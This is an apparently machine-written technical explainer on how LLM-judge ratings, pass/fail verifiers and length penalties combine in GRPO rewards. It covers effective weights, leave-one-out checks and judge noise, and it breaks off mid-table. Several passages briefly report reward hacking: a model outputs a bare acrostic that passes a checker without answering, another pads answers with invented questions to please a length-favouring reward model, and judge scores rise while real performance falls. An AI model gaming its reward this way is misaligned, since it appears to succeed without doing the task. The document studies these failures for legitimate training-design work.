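# Scale and variance mismatch between LLM-judge scores, pass/fail verifier outcomes and penalty terms

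## What is being added together, and how the sum trains the model

Developers use reinforcement learning to refine language models. The model writes responses, each response receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm makes responses with higher rewards more likely. In many current systems, the reward is a sum of parts such as a rating from a second language model, a pass or fail from a test program, and a deduction for excess length. Scale and variance mismatch arises when these parts differ in their units and in how much they vary from one response to the next. A part that varies a lot can then largely determine what the model learns, while a part that hardly varies has almost no effect, even if the developer gave both the same weight.

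Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) observe in *GDPO* that researchers using several rewards generally add them and pass the total to an algorithm so far used mainly with a single reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model, describes adding rewards for correct answers and correct format with equal weight. *Read Before You Use* (2026), which concerns models that handle both images and text, subtracts a length penalty of at most 0.5 from a rating between 0 and 1.

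### The three kinds of term

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to rate a response, usually on a short integer scale. In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues adapted a model for internal use at the company T-Tech, and in one of their trials with an 8-billion-parameter model they asked a judge for a score from 1 to 10. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter judge rates correctness from 1 to 5, and the training code rescales the rating to between 0 and 2 before adding it to the sum. The judge in *Read Before You Use* chooses from 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. These ranges have no natural unit, so the designer's choice of range determines how many points of reward separate a good response from a mediocre one.

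A verifier is a program that checks a response and returns pass (1) or fail (0). For mathematics, *DeepSeek-R1* describes a rule that requires the model to put its final answer in a marked place and compares that answer with the known solution. For programming, a compiler runs the code against a set of test cases. Some designers score a failure as −1 instead of 0, and *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate that model, lists both conventions. Using −1 widens the gap between right and wrong from one point to two, which doubles the weight of correctness relative to the other terms in the sum.

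A penalty term is an amount subtracted for an unwanted property. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, includes a widely copied penalty for length. Responses of up to 16,384 tokens (words or pieces of words) receive no penalty. Beyond that, the penalty rises linearly to 1 at 20,480 tokens, so a response of 18,432 tokens loses half a point. *Read Before You Use* bases the limit on each question's reference answer, with a penalty that starts at twice the answer's length and reaches its maximum of 0.5 at four times that length. Format penalties are simpler, typically a flat deduction of 1 when the response lacks the required structure.

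### Why designers combine them

A verifier checks only one property of a response. Tsymboi and colleagues trained a model to follow formal instructions, using programs to check whether each instruction had been met. One prompt asked how many people in a sample of 250 would have allergies, and required the answer to be an acrostic on the word EXAMPLE. The model printed the seven letters, one per line, and nothing else. This response passes the acrostic check but doesn't answer the question. It was not an isolated case, since the average reward rose during this training while the average response became much shorter.

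A verifier also doesn't measure tone or readability. The first version of DeepSeek's reasoning model, trained only on rule-based rewards, reasoned well but was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one response. The developers later added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that, in a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, this term kept the language consistent but made coding performance slightly worse.

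In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) assign each criterion to either a verifier or an LLM judge. The verifier scores a criterion if a program can extract a value from the response, such as an option letter or a time of day, and compare it with a target. The judge decides whether a response conveys the same meaning as a reference in different words, and awards 0, 0.5 or 1.

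Judges cover more tasks than verifiers, but a model can learn to raise its judge scores without getting better. *DeepSeek-R1* gives its clearest evidence of this for a reward model, which is similar to an LLM judge but is a network trained on preference comparisons to output a score. As training went on, the reward model's scores rose while the trained model's results on programming contests fell. The developers therefore used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps.

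A judge can also give partial credit where a strict check gives none. In *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents*, Tam, Lin and colleagues (2026) train a 4-billion-parameter model to write small software tools. They use all three kinds of signal: whether the tool yields correct answers, how a judge rates its quality, and whether its format is consistent. If the code and its description disagree about the tool's inputs, the format reward is zero, but half of the judge's rating still counts.

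Length needs its own penalty because responses tend to grow without one. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), where a judge scores each response against a list of criteria, responses in most single-judge runs shortened briefly and then kept growing over 100 training steps. Responses stayed short in runs with a Gemini model as judge, which suggests that the growth depends on what the judge rewards. Tsymboi and colleagues saw a more extreme form with an 8-billion-parameter model and a reward model that favoured long answers: the trained model began adding extra questions to its responses and answering them. A length penalty that multiplied the reward brought the average response on one benchmark to 1,274 tokens, below the 1,388 at the start of training. They report that the simpler additive penalties they tried did not stop the exploit.

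More terms are not always better. The survey of DeepSeek-R1 replications cites a study in which models learned the desired format from a well-designed prompt and an accuracy reward, without a format term. Each added term also has its own scale, which the designer has to weigh against the others.

### Four statistics

A small example can show the four quantities needed for the rest of the subject. Suppose a judge rates four responses 6, 8, 8 and 10.

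- The mean is the sum divided by the number of scores, here 8.
- The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The distances are −2, 0, 0 and 2, their squares are 4, 0, 0 and 4, and the variance is 2.
- The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, here 1.41. It is in the same units as the scores, so it serves as a measure of how far apart they typically lie. The word spread will mean the standard deviation of a term among responses to one prompt.
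- The covariance measures whether two terms rise and fall together. For each response, multiply the two distances from the mean, then average the products. If a verifier gives the same four responses 0, 0, 1 and 1, the products are 1, 0, 0 and 1 and the covariance is 0.5. A negative covariance would mean that high ratings tend to go with failures.

The correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations. It always lies between −1 and 1 and does not depend on units. Multiplying every rating by ten makes the standard deviation ten times larger but leaves the correlation unchanged. Adding three points to every rating changes neither.

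### One training step

Most work on this problem uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. One step runs as follows.

The model first writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and training compares them only with one another. *DeepSeek-R1* uses groups of 16, with 32 questions in each step. Liu and colleagues use groups of 4 in one experiment and 16 in another.

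Each term then scores each response. The training code multiplies every score by its coefficient, the nominal weight that the designer chose, and adds the results. With $V_i$ for the verifier outcome of response $i$, $J_i$ for its judge rating and $P_i$ for its penalty (zero or a negative number), the total is

$$R_i = w_V V_i + w_J J_i + w_P P_i$$

Designers usually express their priorities through coefficients. *OG-Rank* (Singh, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) trains a 3-billion-parameter model to rank medical orders for clinicians. It gives a coefficient of 3.0 to the judge's verdict on the decision itself, 2.0 to safety and 1.5 to format, and puts every score on the same range, from −3 to 3, before adding. Scores on the same range can still differ in spread, since one may use the whole range while another stays near the top.

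Next comes the advantage, which expresses how much better than its group a response did. GRPO subtracts the group's mean total and divides by the standard deviation of the group's totals:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

where $G$ is the number of responses in the group. A positive advantage means that the response scored above the group mean, a negative one that it scored below.

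Finally, the algorithm updates the model to make each response's tokens more or less probable. In the gradient that *DeepSeekMath* derives, the advantage sets the direction and strength of this change. An advantage of 2 pushes the probability up twice as strongly as an advantage of 1, and a negative advantage pushes it down. GRPO also limits how far a single update can go, and usually adds a term that keeps the model near an earlier version of itself. Because the advantage is one number for the whole response, the update contains no information about which term in the sum earned the points.

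*OR Else* (2026) notes that conventions for the group's standard deviation vary, and that a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. Some code divides the sum of squared distances from the mean by $G$, the number of responses, and some divides it by $G-1$. For a group of two with totals 0 and 1, the advantages are ±1 with $G$ and ±0.71 with $G-1$. The calculations below use $G$. Singh and colleagues use the distance from the mean without dividing it by the standard deviation.

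### What cancels

Suppose a judge gives every response in a group 8 out of 10. This raises every total and the group mean by the same amount, so subtracting the mean removes the judge's contribution, and the standard deviation does not change. The judge's scores therefore contribute nothing to training on that prompt, whatever their coefficient. The same holds for any constant added to any term. For example, a reward of 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens, which Liu and colleagues use, produces the same advantages as a deduction of 1 for exceeding 4,000 tokens, because the two schemes differ by one point for every response.

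The constant cancels only if it is the same for every response in a group, but it can differ between groups. So it does no harm in itself if a judge is lenient on easy prompts and harsh on hard ones. The cancellation also depends on the terms being added. Yu and colleagues set the whole reward to zero when a response exceeds its length limit. The general level of the scores then matters, because a drop to zero is a much larger loss when totals are near 2 than when they are near 0.2.

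Dividing by the standard deviation also removes any common factor, so multiplying all three coefficients by ten leaves the advantages unchanged, while multiplying only one changes nearly all of them. If every response in a group has the same total, the advantages are all zero and the group contributes no learning signal. *DAPO* avoids this by discarding prompts whose responses are all correct or all wrong and sampling others until the batch is full.

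### A worked example

The table shows eight responses to one prompt. The judge scored each one 7, 8 or 9 out of 10, and these scores enter the sum as 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Two responses passed the verifier. Four were too long and lost between 0.5 and 1.5 points. All three coefficients are 1.

| Response | Verifier | Judge | Length penalty | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.9 | 1.75 |
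| 2 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.32 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.7 | −1.5 | −0.8 | −1.75 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.9 | −1.0 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.7 | −1.0 | −0.3 | −1.10 |

The mean total is 0.55 and the standard deviation is 0.77. Response 1's total is 1.35 above the mean, so its advantage is 1.35 / 0.77 = 1.75.

The ordering is sensible only at the extremes. The best response is correct, short and well rated, and the worst is wrong, very long and poorly rated. In the middle, responses 3, 5 and 6 all failed the verifier, but this training step makes them more likely because they are short in a group where half the responses are not. Response 7 is correct and shares the judge's highest rating, but its total of 0.9 is only slightly higher than the 0.8 of a wrong but short response, even though all the coefficients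 are equal.

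## Calculate how much each term counts

The three terms in the worked example had equal coefficients but unequal influence, because a term's influence also depends on how much it varies within the group. A designer can calculate each term's influence from the scores that the training code already produces.

### Nominal and effective weights

Examiners also face this problem when they combine scores from several tests. In 1968, Stanley and Wang distinguished a test's nominal weight from its effective weight. The nominal weight is the number by which the examiner multiplies the test's score. The effective weight depends on how much the test contributes to the differences between students' combined marks.

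Suppose a course mark is half exam and half coursework. Exam scores range from 40 to 95, and coursework scores from 80 to 84. Despite the equal weights, the exam can separate two students by up to 27.5 points in the final mark and the coursework by only 2, so the order of the class depends almost entirely on the exam.

Stanley and Wang made an exception for grading against fixed marks, where the nominal weights are the real ones. If the pass mark is 60 and the exam and coursework are equally weighted, a student with 40 in the exam and 84 in coursework gets 62 and passes. Coursework contributes 42 of those points, even if everyone else did equally well in it. If the teacher instead grades students relative to the class, only differences between students count, and the nominal weights no longer describe how much each part counts.

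GRPO belongs to the second case because it subtracts the group mean from every total. The reward's coefficients therefore don't show how much each term counts in GRPO, though they do when a developer compares the same totals with a fixed threshold, for example by keeping every response above 0.5 to build a training set.

### Splitting the variance of a sum

A response's distance from the mean total is the sum of its weighted distances on the separate terms. For two terms, squaring that sum and averaging over the group gives

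$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = w_1^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X_1) + w_2^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X_2) + 2\,w_1 w_2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X_1, X_2)$$

where $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the terms' scores and $w_1$ and $w_2$ their coefficients. The covariance appears twice because the square of a sum contains each cross product twice. The usual way to divide it is to give one copy to each of the two terms. With any number of terms, term $i$ then contributes

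$$C_i = w_i^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} w_i w_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(X_i, X_j)$$

and its effective weight is $C_i / \mathrm{Var}(R)$. The effective weights of all terms add up to 100%. As *CorrGRPO* (2026) shows, the split of the variance into covariances is exact within each finite group, so it does not need a large sample to hold. It also makes no difference whether the code divides by $G$ or by $G-1$, as long as it does the same throughout.

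For the eight responses, the covariance is 0.025 between verifier and judge, 0 between verifier and penalty, and 0.01875 between judge and penalty. The total variance is 0.5925.

| Term | Coefficient | Own variance | Sum of covariances | Contribution | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 1 | 0.1875 | 0.025 | 0.2125 | 36% |
| Judge | 1 | 0.005 | 0.04375 | 0.04875 | 8% |
| Length penalty | 1 | 0.3125 | 0.01875 | 0.33125 | 56% |

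So the length penalty contributes more than half of the variance, and the judge contributes about a twelfth. Nearly all of the judge's contribution comes from its covariances with the other terms.

$C_i$ equals the covariance of the weighted term with the total, which gives a quicker way to calculate it. The judge's ratings differ from their mean of 0.8 in only four responses, by 0.1, −0.1, 0.1 and −0.1. The totals for those responses differ from the mean total by 1.35, −1.35, 0.35 and −0.85. The products add up to 0.39, and dividing by 8 gives 0.04875 again. Code that logs each term and the total needs to compute only one covariance per term.

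The coefficient is squared in the first part of the formula but not in the second. Singh and colleagues use coefficients of 3.0, 2.0 and 1.5 for three of their terms, which suggests a split of 46%, 31% and 23%. If those terms had equal spreads and no correlation, their effective weights would be 59%, 26% and 15%. A designer can also use the formula to estimate the effect of a change before training. With a coefficient of 5, the judge in the worked example would contribute 25 × 0.005 + 5 × 0.04375, or about 0.34, out of a total variance of 1.06. Its effective weight would rise from 8% to 32%, while the verifier's would fall to 29% and the penalty's to 38%.

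Effective weights are best calculated within each group of responses to the same prompt, because pooling prompts mixes in differences between them that cancel in training. GRPO rescales each group's totals to the same standard deviation, so a sensible summary is the average of the groups' effective weights, leaving out groups in which all totals are equal.

### Why each term gets half of a covariance

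*Variance Allocation and Shapley Value* (Colini-Baldeschi, Scarsini and Vaccari, 2016) uses cooperative game theory to justify giving one copy of the covariance to each term. The paper is about how much each asset adds to the risk of a portfolio, but the mathematics is the same for any sum.

The Shapley value method adds the terms one at a time and records how much each one raises the variance. The result depends on the order, so the method averages over all possible orders. In the worked example, the judge adds 0.005 if it comes first and 0.0925 if it comes last. The average over all six orders is 0.04875, the judge's contribution in the table. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues prove that this average always equals the term's covariance with the total.

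The Shapley value is the only rule with all four of these properties: the contributions add up to the total variance; a term that never changes the variance gets zero; two terms that add the same amount to every combination of the other terms get equal contributions; and the contributions to a weighted sum of two games are the weighted sum of the contributions to each game. The contribution of a merged term is also the sum of the contributions of its parts, so if a judge scores several criteria, a designer can calculate a contribution for each criterion and add them up to get the judge's contribution.

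Effective weights can be negative. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues give the example of two terms in which the second is always −2 times the first. If the first has a variance of 1, so does the total, and the terms contribute −1 and 2 to that variance, or −100% and 200%. In a reward, the first term could be a judge that favours long responses and the second a length penalty that outweighs it. Responses the judge rates higher would then tend to have lower totals, so training would on average favour responses it rates lower. Negative effective weights are worth looking for because they show that the other terms more than offset a term's effect on the total. If two terms cancel exactly, every total is the same and both contributions are zero, however much each term varies.

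### Correlation with the advantage

A different way to measure a term's importance is to see how closely its scores follow the advantages. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derive this correlation for GRPO. With coefficients of 1, their Theorem 1 is

$$\mathrm{Corr}(X_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} \mathrm{Cov}(X_i, X_j)}{\sigma_i\,\sigma}$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the spread of term $i$ and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the total. They state the theorem for infinitely large groups and add that in a finite group the same formula applies to the variances and covariances measured there.

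The effective weight divides the term's contribution $C_i$ from above by the variance of the total. The correlation divides $C_i$ by the term's own spread times the spread of the total, so a small spread doesn't by itself lower a term's correlation.

Ichihara and colleagues rescale each term separately because they conclude from the theorem that the advantage correlates more strongly with higher-variance terms. This holds when the terms are uncorrelated, since the formula then reduces to $\sigma_i / \sigma$, but it can fail when they are correlated. Two uncorrelated terms with standard deviations of 1 and 5, for example, have correlations of 0.20 and 0.98 with the advantage. In the worked example, the correlations are 0.64 for the verifier, 0.77 for the penalty and 0.90 for the judge, even though the judge's variance is under 1% of the total.

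The judge's ratings correlate with the total because they agree with both of the other terms. The judge gave its two highest ratings to the two correct responses, and its two lowest to wrong responses that were also too long. A total made up mostly of correctness and brevity will correlate strongly with such ratings, even if the judge hardly affects it. If training raises the total, the judge's ratings will probably rise too, but this wouldn't show that the judge caused the increase.

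Other definitions give other figures. For the judge in the worked example, the candidates are:

- 0.09%, if only the part of its ratings that the other two terms cannot predict counts as its contribution
- 0.8%, if its own variance counts and the covariances do not
- 8%, if it gets half of each shared amount, as in the effective weight
- 80%, the share of the variance in the totals that a straight-line prediction from the judge's ratings alone would reproduce

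Carlson (2014), in *What Differential Weighting of Subsets of Items Does and Does Not Accomplish*, shows that a term's unique contribution to the variance of a combined score has an unambiguous definition if and only if the terms are uncorrelated. No calculation can therefore settle how much each term counts when they are correlated. Carlson explains this by drawing each term as a line whose length is its spread, with uncorrelated terms at right angles. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared length of the total is then the sum of the squared lengths of the terms. At any other angle, it differs from that sum by an amount that belongs to the terms jointly. *Regression Analysis of Linear Composite Variance*, a much earlier paper by Creager and Valentine, had already reviewed the dispute over how to define each term's contribution and proposed a method that uses a series of regressions.

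The effective weight is still a good first figure, because it takes little compute, adds up to 100% across terms and shows which terms work against the total. But terms are normally correlated in language model training, so the effective weight needs a check that does not depend on how one divides the part they share.

### Leave one term out

You can check how much a term counts by removing it from the sum, recomputing the advantages, and comparing them with the originals. This method uses the quantity that enters the update and requires no decision about covariances. The results for the worked example are as follows.

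| Response | All terms | Without verifier | Without judge | Without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct, short) | 1.75 | 1.01 | 1.77 | 1.73 |
| 2 (wrong, slightly long) | −0.32 | 0.00 | −0.35 | −0.51 |
| 3, 5 and 6 (wrong, short) | 0.32 | 0.84 | 0.35 | −0.51 |
| 4 (wrong, very long) | −1.75 | −1.85 | −1.77 | −0.71 |
| 7 (correct, long) | 0.45 | −0.67 | 0.35 | 1.73 |
| 8 (wrong, long) | −1.10 | −1.01 | −1.06 | −0.71 |

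Removing the judge changes no advantage by more than about 0.1, and no advantage changes sign. The only visible effect is on response 7, which would tie with the three wrong but short responses without the judge. On this prompt, the other terms account for nearly all of the differences in advantage, which the judge's correlation of 0.90 did not show.

Removing the penalty changes response 7's advantage by 1.27 and turns the advantages of responses 3, 5 and 6 negative. Removing the verifier reverses the sign of response 7's advantage. The correlation between the old and new advantages is 0.999 without the judge, 0.83 without the verifier and 0.69 without the penalty. Ranking the terms by how much their removal lowers this correlation gives the same order as their effective weights here, but the two rankings can differ when terms are strongly correlated.

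*GDEPO* (2026) proves that a correct response can receive a negative advantage when the correctness reward is added to other terms. This nearly happens in the worked example. If response 7 had been as long as response 4, it would have lost 1.5 points instead of 1. Its total would have been 0.4, below the new group mean of 0.49, and training would have made a correct response less likely. The sign of the advantage is therefore especially worth checking for correct responses, and counting the negative ones takes one line of code. Whether a given count is a fault depends on the designer's priorities, since a strict length limit might be worth losing some correct answers.

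The leave-one-out check can understate a term's importance in two ways. First, if two terms duplicate each other, removing either one may change little even though together they matter a great deal. For example, if the reward consists of two judges that always agree, dropping either leaves every advantage unchanged. Designers with several similar terms should therefore also remove them as a group. Second, the check only covers responses that the current model writes. A judge that changes nothing today may be the only term that would give a low score to an exploit the model has not yet found, such as the empty acrostic that Tsymboi and colleagues observed. A small leave-one-out effect is a reason to examine a term, and perhaps to call a judge on fewer responses, but it does not prove that the term is useless.

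I would recompute the advantages with each term left out on a few hundred logged groups before a long run.

### From spread to learning

The advantage is only one of two factors in a response's contribution to the update. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that the other factor depends on the response's tokens and the current model, and is the same whatever method produced the advantage. Two responses with equal advantages can therefore change the model by different amounts.

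That other factor is the gradient of the log-probability. For each of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, the gradient gives how fast the logarithm of the response's probability rises as that parameter increases. Its average over all the responses the model might write is zero, because probabilities must add up to one, so making some responses more likely makes others less likely.

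The gradient of the expected reward is the average of the reward times this quantity. Since the second factor averages to zero, the average product is a covariance, and covariances of sums can be taken apart:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[R] = \mathrm{Cov}(R, \nabla \log \pi) = \sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{Cov}(X_i, \nabla \log \pi)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to a response. Each term's contribution to the policy gradient for a parameter is its coefficient times the covariance between its scores and the derivative of $\log \pi$ with respect to that parameter. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the total reward, but within a group this scales every term's contribution by the same factor.

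Covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation. A term's effect on any one parameter is therefore its coefficient, times its standard deviation, times the standard deviation of the gradient for that parameter, times the correlation between the term and that gradient, which lies between −1 and 1. A small standard deviation limits a term's effect, and a large one increases it only if the term's scores vary with something the parameter changes.

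Two imaginary parameters illustrate this for the eight responses. Increasing the first shortens the model's responses. Its gradient is 1 for the four responses without a length penalty and −1 for the other four. Increasing the second makes the responses more accurate, and its gradient is 3 for the two correct responses and −1 for the six wrong ones.

| Term | Effective weight | Share of the pull on brevity | Share of the pull on accuracy |
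|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 36% | 0% | 88% |
| Judge | 8% | 5% | 12% |
| Length penalty | 56% | 95% | 0% |

The penalty contributes 56% of the reward variance but does not affect the training signal for accuracy, because correct and wrong responses in this group had the same average length. In a real model, parameters affect many properties of a response at once, so the effects on length and accuracy never separate this cleanly. The effective weight is best understood as a summary of how much each term contributes to differences in reward, but the direction of learning also depends on what the model can easily change.

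*Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the effects of a change in reward into scale, rotation and variance. Scale is a change in the length of the expected gradient, rotation is a change in its direction, and variance is a change in how noisy the estimates of it are. The paper extends this division to a version of GRPO without clipping or the KL penalty. Adding a term to a reward can have all three effects at once, and the term's effective weight doesn't distinguish them.

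As an extreme case, suppose a designer added a fourth term of random numbers with a variance of 0.5925, equal to that of the other three terms combined. Its effective weight would be about 50%. On average it has no covariance with the gradient, so it would give training no direction, although it would make some responses in any single group more likely by chance. It would also increase the standard deviation of the total by a factor of about 1.41, which would weaken the effect of the useful terms by 29%. Judge ratings contain some of this noise, which adds to their spread like any other variation.

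### Evidence that low spread slows learning

Razin and co-authors have studied the link between spread and learning in two papers, both for rewards that consist of a single score. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove an upper limit on the expected gradient for one prompt. With rewards between −1 and 1, it is

$$\|\nabla V\| \le 6\,L\,\gamma\,\sigma^{2/3}$$

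where $V$ is the expected reward for the prompt, $L$ is the maximum length of a response in tokens, $\gamma$ measures how strongly the network's outputs react to its parameters, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward. If the spread becomes eight times smaller, the limit becomes four times lower. This happens even if the model's average reward on the prompt is poor and there is much left to learn. Since the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, the same kind of limit applies to each term of a combined reward.

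Their experiments used GPT-2 and T5-base, which are small models by current standards. In three of seven text datasets, they found many prompts with a low spread and a poor average reward, and training changed the reward on these prompts less than on others. Good responses may just have been too rare for the model to sample, so the researchers also used small classification tasks where they could calculate the exact gradient. Learning was still very slow on the prompts with low spread.

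Raising the learning rate did not help on NarrativeQA, a dataset of questions about texts, where training reached an average reward of 0.10 with the default rate and at most 0.05 with higher ones. It reached 0.54 when the model first learned from examples of good answers. Adam, the standard algorithm for adjusting the size of updates, did not solve the problem either, because it rescales the gradient of a whole batch and leaves each prompt's share unchanged. GRPO's division also leaves each term's share unchanged. It brings the totals of a low-spread group back to a standard deviation of 1, but only after the terms have been added, so it cannot restore the influence of a small term that a larger one has outweighed.

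In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove a lower limit on the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount. The limit doubles when the variance of the reward falls to an eighth of its previous value. They also trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with seven reward functions, all normalised to a common scale, and used a separate reward model as the true reward, in place of human preferences. One of the seven ranked every pair of responses correctly but scored them close together, with a variance of 0.11. The five ordinary reward models made many ranking errors but had variances between 0.31 and 0.63.

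The perfectly accurate function raised the true reward more slowly than less accurate ones did. After one pass through the data, a function's variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the increase in its own score and 0.83 with the increase in the true reward. The average of variance and accuracy correlated more strongly with the increase in the true reward, at 0.94. Seven functions are a small sample for a correlation, but the pattern fits the theory. It suggests that a judge that ranks responses well can still provide a poor training signal if it rates nearly all of them 8 out of 10.

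The same paper contains the clearest evidence that spread is not enough. In a second experiment with four public reward models, one had the highest variance for every model the researchers trained. Training on it produced the largest increase in its own score, but the true reward did not rise correspondingly because the reward model was inaccurate. A designer who increases a term's spread without checking its accuracy could likewise make a model learn quickly in the wrong direction.

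Razin and colleagues also show that the same reward model can produce high reward variance with one language model and low variance with another. A term's effective weight therefore depends on the language model being trained, and it changes as that model learns. If the model in the worked example learned to keep within the length limit and nothing else changed, including the coefficients, the penalty would stop varying. The verifier's effective weight would then rise from 36% to 88% and the judge's from 8% to 12%.

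The training code should log effective weights throughout the run, because they can look balanced in the first few steps of a run that later goes wrong. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) examines cases in which a secondary reward gradually takes over from the main one, and reports that changing the reward weights affected when the takeover began but not its final outcome.

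## Measure the spread and the noise of judge ratings

In the worked example, the judge rated eight quite different responses 7, 8 or 9 out of 10. After rescaling, these ratings have a spread of 0.07, compared with 0.43 for the verifier. LLM judges often bunch their ratings like this. Part of this small spread is random, because a judge may rate the same response differently the second time. A larger coefficient amplifies the random part as much as the useful part, so a designer should measure both before raising the judge's coefficient.

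### Why ratings cluster

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su et al., 2025) tested 12 judges with 7 to 70 billion parameters on 5,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. The judges rated each response ten times, without seeing the other response or a reference answer. On a scale from 1 to 10, preferred responses often averaged above 8, and rejected ones averaged only slightly lower. With some judges, even rejected responses averaged between 7 and 8.

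The researchers attribute this to most responses looking good in isolation. A modern language model rarely writes anything obviously bad, and a judge that sees one fluent answer at a time has no other answer to compare it with. The scale then removes small differences. If a judge uses only the top three steps of a five-point scale, two responses have to differ a good deal to get different ratings.

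The usual practice of recording the judge's most likely rating also discards information. The judge computes a probability for each possible rating before it outputs one. Suppose it gives one response a 60% chance of an 8, 30% of a 9 and 10% of a 7, and another response 60% for an 8, 10% for a 9 and 30% for a 7. The probability-weighted average is 8.2 for the first response and 7.8 for the second, but both are recorded as 8.

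This produces many ties. On the five-point scale, Llama 70B rated the preferred response strictly higher in 50.1% of pairs and at least as high in 92.6%, so it tied the two in 42.5%. InternLM2.5 20B tied them in 69%. Ties may be even more common in training, where all the responses in a group come from the same model and tend to be similar.

Judges also differ in how much of the scale they use, and some use very little of it. In *Correct Is Not Enough*, Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) asked a 7-billion-parameter judge to rate 600 samples of reasoning written during training, and it gave 573 of them the maximum rating. If the ratings were independent, about 69% of groups of eight samples would receive only top ratings.

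*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses two statistics that show this problem in training logs. The tie rate is the share of response pairs within a group that have identical rewards, and the uniformity rate is the share of groups in which every response has the same reward. Both are worth calculating from the judge's ratings alone, because other terms can break ties in the total reward and hide them. In the worked example, 8 of the 28 pairs have equal judge ratings, so the tie rate is 29%.

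### When every rating is the same

A constant rating cancels when the designer adds it to other terms. Han and colleagues show that multiplying by the judge's rating doesn't avoid the problem either. In TraceLift, their training method, one model writes reasoning and a second, frozen model uses it to produce the answer, which a verifier checks. The reward is

$$R_i = 0.5\,V_i + 0.5\,s_i\,u_i$$

where $V_i$ is the verifier outcome, $s_i$ the rating of the reasoning and $u_i$ the uplift, which is how much more often the second model succeeds with the reasoning than without it.

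Let $q_i$ be the probability of success with reasoning $i$ and $q_0$ the probability without any. If the rating is the same number $c$ for the whole group, the expected reward is

$$0.5\,q_i + 0.5\,c\,(q_i - q_0) = 0.5\,(1+c)\,q_i - 0.5\,c\,q_0$$

The last part is the same for every response, and the first part rises with $q_i$ alone. The judge therefore adds nothing to the ranking, which is the same as it would be if the reward were the probability of success. GRPO removes the factor $1+c$ when it divides by the standard deviation. An algorithm that only subtracts the mean would keep that factor, so a constant rating would make its updates larger without making them more informative.

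This lemma describes expected rewards. In an actual group, $V_i$ and the measured uplift both vary randomly, and $c$ still determines how much of the uplift's random variation enters the total.

The experiment fits the lemma fairly well. With a 7-billion-parameter model on four programming benchmarks, training with the verifier alone gave an average of 52.3%. Adding the prompted judge, whose scores were saturated, gave 51.5%. Replacing that judge with a reward model trained to tell good reasoning from subtly damaged versions of it gave 54.9%. Rewarding better reasoning could evidently help, but the prompted judge rarely distinguished good reasoning from bad.

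### Separate signal from noise

Even when a judge's ratings have a reasonable spread, much of it may be due to chance. When Girrbach and colleagues repeated each rating ten times, the most consistent judges gave their most frequent rating 70 to 80% of the time, and the least consistent only 40 to 50%. They sampled the ratings at a temperature of 0.7, which allows a judge to output numbers other than the most likely one.

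Even 80% agreement can be a problem when ratings are bunched. Suppose a judge gives its usual rating four times in five and one point more the rest of the time. On a ten-point scale rescaled to a maximum of 1, this produces a variance of 0.0016, almost a third of the judge's total variance of 0.005 in the worked example.

To separate the two, treat each rating as the sum of a repeatable part and a random part:

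$$J_i^{(1)} = T_i + e_i^{(1)}, \qquad J_i^{(2)} = T_i + e_i^{(2)}$$

Here $T_i$ is the average rating that the judge would give response $i$ if it rated it many times, and $e_i$ is the deviation on one occasion. The random parts of two independent ratings have no covariance on average, so the covariance between the first and second set of ratings estimates the variance of $T$. The procedure is:

1. Collect groups of responses from the model in training, for a few hundred prompts.
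2. Rate every response twice, with the judge prompt and temperature that training will use.
3. Within each group, calculate the covariance between the two sets of ratings. This is the signal variance.
4. Subtract it from the average variance of the two sets. The remainder is the noise variance.
5. Average both results over the groups.

As with effective weights, the calculation has to be done within each group, because pooling the groups would overstate the signal. With more than two ratings per response, the signal variance is the average covariance over all pairs of rating sets.

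For the worked example, suppose the judge rates the eight responses again and gives the same rating to four of them.

| Response | First rating | Second rating | Total with first | Total with second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct, short) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 2 (wrong, slightly long) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 (wrong, short) | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 4 (wrong, very long) | 0.7 | 0.8 | −0.8 | −0.7 |
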